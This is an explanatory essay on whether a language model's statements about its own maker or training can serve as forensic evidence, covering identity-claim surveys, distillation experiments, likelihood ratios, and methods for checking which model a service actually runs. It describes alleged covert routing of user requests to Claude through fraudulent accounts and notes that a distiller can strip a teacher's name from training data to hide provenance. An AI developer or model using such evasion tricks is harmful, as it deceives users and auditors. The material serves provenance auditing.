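# Can a Language Model's Statements About Its Own Training Serve as Evidence?

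## Claims about a model's origin and what counts as evidence for them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a piece of text about the size of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Qwen run on these models, and people often ask them where they come from. Here, a self-report is anything a model says about its maker, ancestry, training data or training method. An identity claim is a self-report that names the model or its developer, such as "I am Claude". Auditors, litigants and governments quote such statements as evidence.

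Some models' statements about their origin are plainly wrong. *who do llms self identify as*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, put short identity questions to 190 models with no other instructions. When asked "What company made you?", one model from Alibaba, the Chinese company behind Qwen, replied that its creator was Anthropic, the American company behind Claude. In the same survey, an Anthropic model answering a question in Chinese introduced itself as Qwen and named Alibaba Cloud as its developer. If the first answer proved that Alibaba had copied Claude, the second would prove that Anthropic had copied Qwen. What we can conclude from such an answer depends on what "copied" means and on how often models give the answer when nobody has copied anything.

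### How one model can come from another

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers usually set them in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, code and web pages. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant, so it may follow a question with another question. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, typically by training it first on example dialogues and then with some form of reward for the answers that raters prefer. Post-training uses far less text. For OLMo 2, an openly documented model that Šekrst (2026) traced stage by stage in *Who Put the I in AI?*, the example dialogues came to about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. A model usually acquires its name in post-training, though it can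 also acquire one in other ways.

One model descends from another if someone made its weights by further training, merging or editing the other's weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar formal definition, in which a model *f* is a provenance model of *g* if *g* results from "lighter customizations" of *f*, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of text) or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). The word "lighter" leaves unclear how much customization is allowed. Under the definition used here, a model descends from the one its weights came from, however much those weights have since changed.

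In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. A model can therefore start from one company's weights and learn from another company's model. DeepSeek (2025) made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples that it had prepared with its own model, R1. An examiner who compared weights would trace the model to Alibaba, while one who studied its reasoning might trace it to DeepSeek, and both would be right. The training methods also differ. DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on R1, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the students learned from R1's outputs and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

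### Five claims that people run together

"Where does this model come from?" can thus mean at least five things, and the answers can differ widely for a single model. For example, the software company Cursor released a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users noticed references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base.

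| Claim | Question | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which model is answering? | Composer 2, if the service delivers what it advertises |
| Descent | Whose weights does it descend from? | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 |
| Distillation | Whose outputs did a developer train it on? | Unsettled, because Kimi K2.5's own teachers are in doubt |
| Training texts | Which texts did a developer train it on? | For Cursor's share, mostly code; that does not settle whether any one repository is included |
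| Method | How, when and with how much computing power? | Further pretraining, then reinforcement learning; Cursor puts the base's share of the computing power at about a quarter |

Composer 2's descent from Kimi K2.5 is very well established, because its developer, Cursor, has admitted it. But the admission is not evidence for or against the distillation claim. *some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier LessWrong survey of 102 models, reports that K2.5 sometimes introduces itself as Claude when a user types "hi". If Moonshot did train K2.5 on Claude's outputs, Composer 2 has inherited the effects through its weights, even if Cursor never queried Claude. A perfect match between the weights of Composer 2 and K2.5 would not show whether Moonshot did this, because the weights would match regardless of whose outputs K2.5 was trained on. It also would not show how much work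 Cursor did afterwards. The figure of a quarter comes from a Cursor vice president, and checking it would require training records.

Distillation and ordinary training on web text can also be hard to tell apart. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) distinguishes between tracing an output to upstream models and identifying the data a model has memorised. In practice the two overlap, because the web now contains many chatbot transcripts, and a developer who scrapes it will train on some of them without intending to distil anyone's model. "Trained on Claude's outputs" is then true in a weak sense, which a court should not mistake for a deliberate effort to copy the model.

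The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, distinguishes between the source of a trace, the activity that left it there, and whether anyone committed an offence. It tells experts to make clear which of these levels a finding addresses, and suggests that they also name the levels it does not. Examiners of models would also benefit from doing this. For example, the finding "These weights descend from K2.5" is about a source, and doesn't settle whether anyone broke a licence.

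### What the examiner can see

An examiner's access determines which of the five claims they can test. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. White-box access gives the examiner the weights and the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

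Papers define white-, grey-, and black-box access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but not the model's weights or training data, and it counts training data as part of white-box access. It is safer to state what the investigator has, whether that is text only, token probabilities, weights, or training records.

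A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model and still know nothing about its training data, while a court might obtain a developer's records without the weights. Each level also suits different claims. Text is enough to collect identity claims and to compare a model's answers with those of known models. Token probabilities let an examiner measure how probable a passage is under the model, which helps in testing whether the passage was in the training data. With the weights, an examiner can look directly for signs that the model descends from another, provided the suspected parent's weights are also available. Claims about dates and computing power mostly have to be checked against records, which are themselves statements by an interested party.

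### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose the claim is that a developer trained a model on Claude's outputs, and the evidence is that the model calls itself Claude. The likelihood ratio compares how probable that evidence is in two situations:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Say that 40% of models with such training call themselves Claude in a fixed test, and 10% of models without it do so. (The figures are invented.) The ratio is 4. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on an existing opinion, with the opinion expressed as odds, that is, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

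posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

If other information gives the claim a 30% probability, the prior odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or about 63%. Counting models gives the same answer. Of 100 models like this one, 30 had the training, and 12 of those call themselves Claude. Of the 70 that did not have the training, 7 also call themselves Claude. So 12 of the 19 models that call themselves Claude had the training. If the prior were 5%, the same evidence would raise it only to about 17%.

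The ratio of 4 therefore does not mean that the claim is four times as likely to be true as false. Lawyers call that mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator wants experts to disclaim it explicitly, and leaves the final judgement to whoever hears all the evidence. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"*, an article on forensic pathology and anthropology, likewise says that experts should address only the ratio, because the prior rests on information outside their field.

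For self-reports, the hard part of the likelihood ratio to estimate is the denominator, the probability that the model would make the same statement if the alternative explanation were true. Estimating it requires a set of models with known training histories, and its value depends on the alternative being considered. A model calling itself Claude may strongly favour deliberate distillation over no exposure to Claude, but hardly favour it over accidental training on Claude transcripts from the web. When the ratio would be near 1 whatever the examiner observed, the Regulator advises telling the client that the method may not be able to address the question.

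Many tests of origin report a p-value instead. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), from the American Statistical Association, defines it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. In a test of descent, the statistical model usually includes a null hypothesis, such as that the two language models are unrelated. A p-value of 0.01 then means that unrelated models would look at least this similar one time in a hundred. It does not mean there is a 1% chance the models are unrelated, because the calculation assumes that they are.

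The gap between those two readings can be very wide. If an examiner compares a suspect model with 1,000 candidate parents, one of which is the true parent, about ten unrelated candidates will pass a threshold of 0.01 by chance. The true parent will probably pass too, so a candidate that passes has roughly a one in eleven chance of being the right one. For ordinary experiments, *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* puts the risk that a result with a p-value near 0.05 is a false positive at 26% if the hypothesis had an even chance of being true beforehand, and at 76% if it had a one in ten chance.

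A small p-value by itself also does not show how two models are related. They can fail a test of unrelatedness because one descends from the other, because both descend from a third, or perhaps because both learned from the same teacher model.

### Testimony and trace

When the LessWrong survey asked one of Moonshot's Kimi models what to call it, the model answered "Claude" and added, "That's the name Anthropic gave me." This has the form of testimony, which is as reliable as the speaker's knowledge and honesty. But it can also be read as a trace of whatever text shaped the model, much as an accent suggests where somebody grew up regardless of what they say about it. A trace doesn't require the model to know anything, and it can be informative even when the statement is false.

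Šekrst sets two conditions for reading a model's statements as testimony. Šekrst's paper is about models' reports about consciousness, and this section extends the conditions to models' statements about their origin.

The reference condition requires "I" in the report to refer to the system that produces the report. Base models don't meet this condition. In the OLMo 2 base model, 74% of the passages where an AI spoke in the first person about itself came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot, so the "I" in those passages referred to a character. Šekrst does not dispute that "I" can refer to the deployed system in released assistants. Questions about origin add a complication because "who made you?" has one answer for Composer 2 as a product and another for the weights it started from.

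The causation condition requires that the reported fact help cause the report. Šekrst gives the example of a tape of someone saying that it is raining. A listener can't learn today's weather from the tape, however clear the words are. The natural test is whether the answer would have changed if the fact had been different and the prompt the same.

A model's answer about its origin often does not depend on which model it descends from. A company can take Qwen's weights and train them on a few dialogues in which the assistant credits the company, which changes the answer but not the ancestry. The Anthropic model that named Alibaba in Chinese presumably had the same weights when it answered in English, so the difference between its answers cannot reflect a difference in parent model.

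A model's claims about its origin have one advantage as evidence over its claims about consciousness. Šekrst's argument rests partly on the fact that nobody involved in post-training can observe whether a model is conscious, so no such observation can shape what the model learns to say. Developers, however, know who they are. If Alibaba trains a model to say that Alibaba made it, that fact helps cause the statement, through the people who wrote the training examples. This arguably meets the causation condition, but the user is getting the developer's claim secondhand, and it deserves only as much trust as the developer does. Examiners most need a model's testimony when its parent or teacher model is undisclosed, but in that case the developer has every reason to keep the fact out of the training examples.

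Šekrst holds that self-reports are still "excellent evidence about something, namely where they came from", where "they" refers to the sentences. A sentence naming Claude came from text that named Claude, and that text could have been a teacher's output, a scraped transcript or a news story. A model's failure to name Claude is no clearer as evidence. A commenter on *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, writing about Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model that also calls itself Claude, points out that a distiller could automatically replace the teacher's name throughout the training data.

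## Where a model's statements about itself come from

A language model contains no record of its own training. At each training step, a program compares the model's predictions with a batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. The final weights hold the combined effect of these adjustments. A model can recite some of the passages that appeared often in its training text, but the weights don't record where a passage came from, or who ran the training and when. So when someone asks a model who made it, the model produces a likely continuation of the prompt, as it does with any other question, rather than looking up the answer.

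Models often sound more certain than this allows. The survey *some models don't identify with their official name* includes follow-up questions about how the models knew their identity. Kimi K2 Thinking replied that its identity was "a property of my system: my weights, my training data, my architecture", none of which it could examine. Kimi K2.5, which had claimed to be Claude, said in one run that it could not inspect its own code or weights. Qwen3.5 Plus had named Google as its developer, then switched to Qwen when the user supplied the right name. That correction adds no evidence, because the user had just provided the answer.

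A model rarely learns about itself from pretraining, since people wrote nearly all of that text before the model existed. Models built with nanochat, a small open-source chatbot project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, are one example. By default, such a model "doesn't know anything about itself", according to the project's guide *custom identity*. People who want to change this write a file of facts about the bot, have another language model turn the facts into sample conversations, and mix those into post-training.

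A model's answers about its origin come mainly from the system prompt, post-training examples that teach it a name, transcripts of other assistants in the pretraining text, and the writing style it has learned.

### The system prompt

A model's statements about itself can come directly from the system prompt, a set of instructions that whoever runs the model places before the conversation, often out of the user's sight. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, OpenAI (2025) tells developers that the system message should always include the sentence "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." Developers who want the model to use another name should put that name in a separate message. A gpt-oss model that calls itself ChatGPT may therefore be repeating its input.

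A model can receive a system prompt even when the user leaves it blank. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* notes that Qwen2.5 has a default system prompt that begins "You are Qwen". The software that formats the conversation inserts this prompt when the user supplies none, so an examiner may tell the model its name without realizing it.

Without such a sentence, a model can give its name inconsistently. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models would correct a questioner who assumed the wrong identity, for example by asking what version of Claude they were. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest, ostensibly the same model as GPT-4o, showed significant confusion when queried through the API, the interface for programmers. This is probably because API requests do not include the ChatGPT website's system prompt, though the two models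 could also have differed in other ways. The question also supplies a false name, so the test partly measures how readily a model accepts a false premise.

A name that comes from the system prompt is a claim by whoever wrote the prompt, so an examiner can learn almost nothing about the weights from it.

### Names taught in post-training

Developers can also train a model to give its name, and this takes very few examples. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 on data that Ai2 has published. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 prompts in that data teach the model who it is. These were enough for Tülu 3 to learn that Ai2 made it, but they also led it to sometimes credit Ai2 with other companies' models.

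To trace the error, Murray and colleagues took a wrong answer and searched the training data for the 1,000 closest matches to its key feature, which was crediting an AI model to Ai2. Of these matches, 212 came from questions about who created an AI model, a high count given how few identity prompts the data contain. Tülu 3 had apparently learned something closer to "when asked who made an AI, answer Ai2" than a fact about itself, and the same examples led to both its right answer about itself and its wrong answer about Claude.

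Post-training can also change what a model's "I" refers to. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of several self-concepts. One version of each model learned to say that it was its weights, another that it was the process currently running, and another that it was its preferences. They then told each model about an identical copy running elsewhere and asked whether the copy was itself. Before this training, fewer than 1% of answers were yes. Afterwards, 70% were yes in the weights version, 83% in the preferences version and none in the running-process version. Because the versions started from the same models and faced the same question, the difference must come from the dialogues, which means that a model's confident account of what it is can depend entirely on which dialogues a developer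 chose.

### Transcripts of other assistants

A model can also learn the name of another developer's assistant during pretraining, from chatbot transcripts on the web. DeepSeek gives this explanation for its V3 base model. It says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. It denies deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in an innocent explanation, but the mechanism is plausible, and researchers can check it in models whose training data is public.

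The pretraining text of OLMo-3, an open model from Ai2, mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times, nearly a thousand times as often as DeepSeek (65,831). If a model identifies itself by default as the assistant mentioned most often in its training text, it will usually identify itself as ChatGPT. This is consistent with *Just Ask* (2026), which found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

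But a model can know about chatbots without speaking as one. Šekrst separated the two by following two families of models through training. Pythia's training text, the Pile, predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, while OLMo 2's pretraining text includes them. Šekrst ran the same prompts on 34 saved versions of a small Pythia model, 32 of an OLMo 2 base model, and OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training. Šekrst also counted telltale phrases in the training text.

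The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile. In Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the example dialogues used for post-training, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion. The models' own output changed at the same point:

| Model and stage | Format of the prompt | Continuations that describe the speaker as an AI |
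|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all saved versions | Plain text | 0.15% |
| OLMo 2, end of main pretraining | Plain text | 1.8% |
| OLMo 2, after example dialogues | Chat template | 31.1% |
| OLMo 2, after example dialogues | Plain text | 7.1% |
| OLMo 2, finished assistant | Chat template | 33.8% |
| OLMo 2, finished assistant | Plain text | 5.2% |

OLMo 2 spoke as an AI by default only after a developer trained it on dialogues in which the assistant did so. The base model's rate of talking about itself as an AI rose early in pretraining, but stayed low through trillions of further tokens. This contradicts Šekrst's prediction that transcripts in the pretraining text would be enough to produce the behavior.

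The table also shows the effect of the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst gave the finished assistant the same prompts as plain text, its rate fell from 33.8% to 5.2%, much closer to the base model's. Most of the self-description learned in post-training appeared only when the markers showed that it was the assistant's turn. This comparison may overstate the template's role, because plain text is unfamiliar input for a model trained on chats. Even so, two examiners can get different answers from identical weights because their software formats the question differently.

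Šekrst tested only small models, with at most 1.4 billion weights, and did not measure which company they name. Larger base models trained on more recent text do name companies if the prompt looks like a chat transcript, but their answers can shift.

### Names picked up from writing style

In July 2026 a researcher tested whether a model can acquire another assistant's name from training data that never mentions it. The researcher took everyday requests from No Robots, a public dataset of prompts and human-written answers, and dropped every example that involved chatbot role-play. Six teacher models wrote new answers: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. A filter discarded any example that mentioned a model, a company or anything else about AI, leaving 1,000 for each teacher. The dataset's original answers served as the control.

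The researcher fine-tuned a range of student models on each set by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Each student then answered 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, with no system prompt. GPT-4.1-mini sorted each student's 176 answers by the model family they named.

Before fine-tuning, the base version of OLMo-3-32B claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers and Claude in 4.0%. After fine-tuning on the human answers, it claimed to be GPT in 45.5% and Claude in 2.8%. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers instead raised the GPT claims to 70.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's answers raised the Claude claims to 52.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5's raised them to 54.0%. The other three teachers had little effect on this student. Asked "who do you work for lol", the model named OpenAI in seven of eight answers after learning from GPT-4o, and Anthropic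 in seven of eight after learning from Claude Sonnet 4.

In the control, training on answers written entirely by people raised the rate of GPT claims by 20 points, probably because it taught the model to answer questions like an assistant, and ChatGPT was the assistant most familiar from its earlier training. A claim to be GPT is therefore weak evidence that this student was trained on GPT-4o's answers rather than human ones, with a likelihood ratio of 70.5 ÷ 45.5, or about 1.5. For a claim to be Claude, the ratio between training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers and training on human ones is 52.8 ÷ 2.8, or about 19. The strength of such a claim as evidence can thus depend heavily on which assistant it names. Both ratios describe a single answer from one lightly trained model and can't be applied to a commercial assistant with an unknown history.

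The proposed explanation is that models learn from the web how Claude writes and that a speaker who writes this way calls itself Claude. When fine-tuning then makes a model write in that style, the model also starts calling itself Claude. Three further findings support this explanation.

The effect depended on when the pretraining text was collected. Of nine base models, all except Pythia claimed to be GPT significantly more often after learning from GPT-4o. Claims to be Claude rose in OLMo-3 and later models, and claims to be Gemini rose only in Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5, which are more recent still. Pythia's result makes sense because the Pile, its pretraining dataset, contains hardly any assistant text to learn the association from.

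Students also tended to name the wrong version of the teacher, usually an older, more widely discussed model from the same family. For example, a Qwen model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Knowledge from the web would explain this pattern, but a direct leak from the teacher would not. An examiner should therefore not treat the version a student names as evidence of which version taught it.

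For the third finding, the researcher had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English, with broken grammar and no formatting but the same content. This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three student models tested. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its original 66 percentage points, so it seems to have responded to the content as well as the style.

Other research shows that models can connect style with authorship. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can tell its own writing from that of people and other models after a sentence or two. Earlier studies found that base models could not recognise their own text, but the base models in the July experiment arguably had an easier task, because they only had to associate a style with an assistant that appears all over the web.

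The result also resembles subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. Anthropic's original account of subliminal learning rests partly on a theorem that requires the teacher and student to start from the same initial weights, which Claude and Qwen presumably do not. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that it can occur without shared starting weights, pretraining text or architecture, so it can't be ruled out here just because Claude and Qwen belong to unrelated families. But Claude's answers visibly differ from a person's, and the student could simply have learned from those differences.

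Finished assistants gave much less consistent results than base models. Of the ten tested, Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, and gpt-oss only claimed to be GPT more often than before. The largest effects appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen claimed to be Claude in 0.6% of answers as released, 4.0% after training on human answers and 40.3% after training on Claude's. The Claude-trained Qwen did not adopt Claude's opinions, though. When asked about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China in all five answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 hedged in all five.

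The researcher ran each condition with only one random seed and did not tune the training settings, so small differences between models may be noise. A rise from 2.8% to 52.8% is too large to dismiss as noise, but it is still unknown how common the effect is among commercial assistants.

### When one teacher imitates another

In the July experiment, the style of the text was tied to the model that produced it. A follow-up in August 2026 separated the two by having the teacher models imitate one another. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered the same 1,000 prompts in the manner of each of the other two. In half of the runs the teacher received the name of the model to imitate, and in the other half three anonymous samples of that model's answers. The experimenters removed explicit references to identity and fine-tuned three student models on the results, for a total of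 36 fine-tuning runs.

Students trained on one model's imitation of another, such as Gemini imitating Claude, did not on average start to identify as the imitated model, as they should have if a student takes its name from the style of its training text. Claims to belong to the imitated family were only 0.3 percentage points higher than after training on the same teacher's ordinary answers (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2). Claims to belong to the real producer's family stayed 17.7 points above the level after training on human answers.

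The teachers succeeded at least partly in imitating their targets. A classifier trained to tell the three teachers' ordinary answers apart was correct on 82.1% of answers it had not seen. By its scores, the imitations moved 13.7 points towards the target's style, and the students' own writing on neutral topics moved 10.6 points. Anonymous samples shifted the teachers' style more than three times as far as naming the target did, but they did not cause a larger change in the names that students claimed. The experimenters repeated the clearest case, Gemini imitating GPT, with two more random seeds and again found a large shift in style and no rise in students claiming to be GPT.

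The 17.7-point figure may partly reflect identities the students already had. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss, began with strong identities, which the human answers weakened more than AI-written answers did. When gpt-oss claims to be GPT after learning from GPT-4o, it may be keeping its old name rather than acquiring a new one. The comparison with each teacher's ordinary answers avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that imitation does little to change which name a model gives.

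At least two explanations could reconcile these results with July's. A teacher may leave subtler traces in its text that survive imitation, go undetected by the classifier and transmit the association with its name. Or the imitation may have been too weak, since in 35 of the 36 runs the classifier still gave the real producer the highest score for the student's writing. The "caveman" test does not settle the question, because having GPT-4.1-mini write the new versions changed both the producer of the text and its style, and either change could have removed the effect.

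DeepSeek-V3.1 was again an exception. When Gemini imitated Claude, this student's claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28.4 points if the prompt named Claude, and by 15.9 points if it used anonymous samples. The prompt that named Claude produced the larger shift even though it changed the style less. Perhaps DeepSeek-V3.1 responds to how Claude handles a request as well as to Claude's wording, but nobody has tested this directly.

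Together, the experiments suggest that a model's writing style and the identity it claims are partly separate signals. Both can come from a teacher's outputs, so a model's Claude-like style and its claim to be Claude are not two independent pieces of evidence. But one can also change without the other. A student trained on Gemini's imitations of Claude may write a little more like Claude while still naming Google as its developer, so a mismatch between style and claimed identity does not show that either measurement is wrong.

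### Consequences for evidence

A developer accused of distillation might show that its training data never mention Claude. Given the July experiment, this would not rule out the data as a contributor to the model's claim to be Claude. The claim also does not show that the developer was careless, because a model can still call itself Claude after its training data have been thoroughly filtered.

Web text in the pretraining data is an alternative explanation for many identity claims, but how plausible it is depends on which model is named and when the claimant was trained. ChatGPT is so prominent online that a model can claim to be a GPT model even if its developer used no GPT outputs in post-training. False claims to be Claude were much rarer in the OLMo-3 control, but they could become more common as newer pretraining text includes more of Claude's writing. An examiner who wants to know how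 often models call themselves Claude without being post-trained on its outputs therefore needs to test models with training dates similar to that of the model in question.

A distiller could leave the teacher's name in the training data and still teach the student a different one with a few hundred examples like Ai2's. In the July experiment, the base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took on teachers' names much more readily than the finished assistants did, which suggests that identity training can suppress the effect. Training data can also weaken a model's identity unintentionally, as 1,000 human answers did with DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss. An examiner with access to the weights can try to avoid the trained answer by removing the chat template, or by questioning the base model if the developer has released it. The answers may reflect the pretraining text more closely, but the base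 model will contain no trace of a teacher whose outputs the developer used only in post-training.

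## Checking which model is answering

An examiner can remove the chat template or question a base model only when running the weights directly. Most people who ask a model about itself do so through a company's website or API, and the company decides which model answers. If a user asks Kimi who it is and the service passes the question to Claude, the answer "I am Claude" is true. It is evidence about how Moonshot runs its service but not, by itself, about how Moonshot trained Kimi. The same is true of the answer's style, since Claude wrote it. An examiner therefore needs to know which model is answering before drawing any conclusion from the answer.

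### How the answering model can differ from the advertised one

A service can depart from what it advertises in at least five ways, and they affect identity claims differently.

| What the provider does | Effect on an identity claim | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes requests to a rival's model | The rival's name can be the true one | Compare with the rival's service, and with the advertised model's weights if they are public |
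| Serves a cheaper model under an expensive one's name | The substitute may give its own name | Compare with the developer's own service |
| Compresses or otherwise alters the right model | The name usually stays, but wrong names may become more or less common | Compare samples of output with the original weights |
| Updates the model without notice | Answers from different dates may come from different models | Compare with saved, dated samples |
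| Adds a hidden system prompt | The name may be whatever the prompt supplies | Count the input tokens |

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses "substitution" for cases where a provider replaces the model on every request and "dilution" for cases where it does so on only some. Either can result from a configuration mistake, an attempt to cut costs, or deceit, so showing that the wrong model answered does not show why.

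### The allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek served Claude

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them to Claude's Opus models. Each account averaged five or six requests a day, which could easily pass for ordinary use. Anthropic also says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. A company can therefore use the same requests for both routing and distillation, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

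Anthropic makes a similar allegation about DeepSeek, whose activity it measured over 14 days in July 2026. It says DeepSeek searched incoming requests for signs of a programming tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relayed the requests of selected users to Opus. If so, an examiner who typed "who are you?" into DeepSeek's ordinary chat page would have learned nothing about which model answered those users. To test the allegation, the examiner would have to send requests through the same tools. Those tools also send their own system prompts, which may supply the name Claude.

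Anthropic competes with both companies, but it is well placed to know what reached its own servers. It is less able to tell what Kimi's users saw, though follow-up messages could show this, since a chat service normally resends the earlier conversation with each new message. Anthropic does seem to distinguish between what it received and what users saw. It accuses Xiaomi, another Chinese developer, of replaying saved conversations through Claude for training, but says it found no sign that Xiaomi gave Claude's answers to users.

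Anthropic published no logs with these allegations and says only that it attributes the campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence". It also does not say what share of Kimi's traffic the relayed requests were. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote a particular Kimi answer.

林's *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek had not replied to a query sent outside office hours. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has called US officials' accusations of distillation baseless in fact and in law, but the ministry's statement does not address routing. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) repeats the routing claims as allegations without offering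 separate evidence, and both claims remain unconfirmed.

### Hidden prompts, hosts and reference services

The simplest check is to send a one-word message and see how many input tokens the API reports. APIs commonly report this count because they charge by the token. The researcher who put identity questions to 190 models first sent "hi" and rejected any provider that reported more than ten tokens, including the chat template's markers. A higher count means that something has added text to the prompt. Of the 238 models the researcher started with on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosting companies, 58 had no provider that passed.

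Some models, such as Qwen2.5, have a default system prompt, so a high count is not necessarily suspicious. A low count is not conclusive either, because the provider could misreport it, and an instruction as short as "You are Claude" might fit under a limit of ten tokens. If the weights are public, the examiner can format "hi" with the model's template, count the tokens and check whether the total exactly matches the reported count.

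The examiner should then use one provider throughout. OpenRouter may send two consecutive questions to different providers unless the user names one and turns off the alternatives. The provider can matter even when nobody suspects substitution. In the same survey, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong name significantly more often through Google's Vertex than through Anthropic's own API (p < 0.01), while its rate through Amazon's Bedrock was about the same as through Anthropic's API. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate on Vertex than on Anthropic's API, but the difference was within noise. The researcher suspected the providers' software but did not establish a cause.

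After that, the examiner can compare the service's answers with those from the developer's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These resellers offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer does not, and they don't disclose where their answers come from. The researchers found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, and they tested three of the popular ones. Google's own service for Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while the three resellers' services under the same model name averaged about 37%.

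A gap that large shows that the resellers were not delivering what Google delivers, but it does not identify which model they were using. A small gap is weak evidence that a reseller is honest. Zhang and colleagues found that the small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% on a set of hard science questions, nearly the same as GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%, so whether a buyer notices a substitution may depend on which test they run.

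A developer's own service can't serve as the reference when the developer is suspected of routing requests to another model. For Kimi, the best reference is a set of published weights running on a machine that the examiner controls. If the model still calls itself Claude there, routing cannot be the cause, and questions about its training, such as those in the dispute over Kimi K3, become relevant. If it calls itself Claude only on Moonshot's service, the cause could be routing or a hidden prompt.

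### Comparing two samples of output

Models usually answer the same prompt differently each time, so examiners need to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem, in which one sample comes from a trusted copy of the model and the other from the service. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer to each prompt is equally probable from either source. The test works as follows:

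1. Choose a set of prompts and fix the settings. The main experiments used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the trusted copy, and ten from the service.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token, or the same character if the service returns only text.
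4. Average these counts for pairs within the trusted sample, pairs within the service's sample, and pairs with one answer from each. Then calculate:

   difference = average within trusted sample + average within service's sample − 2 × average between samples

5. Mix the two samples together, split them again at random and recalculate the difference. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the proportion of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the original.

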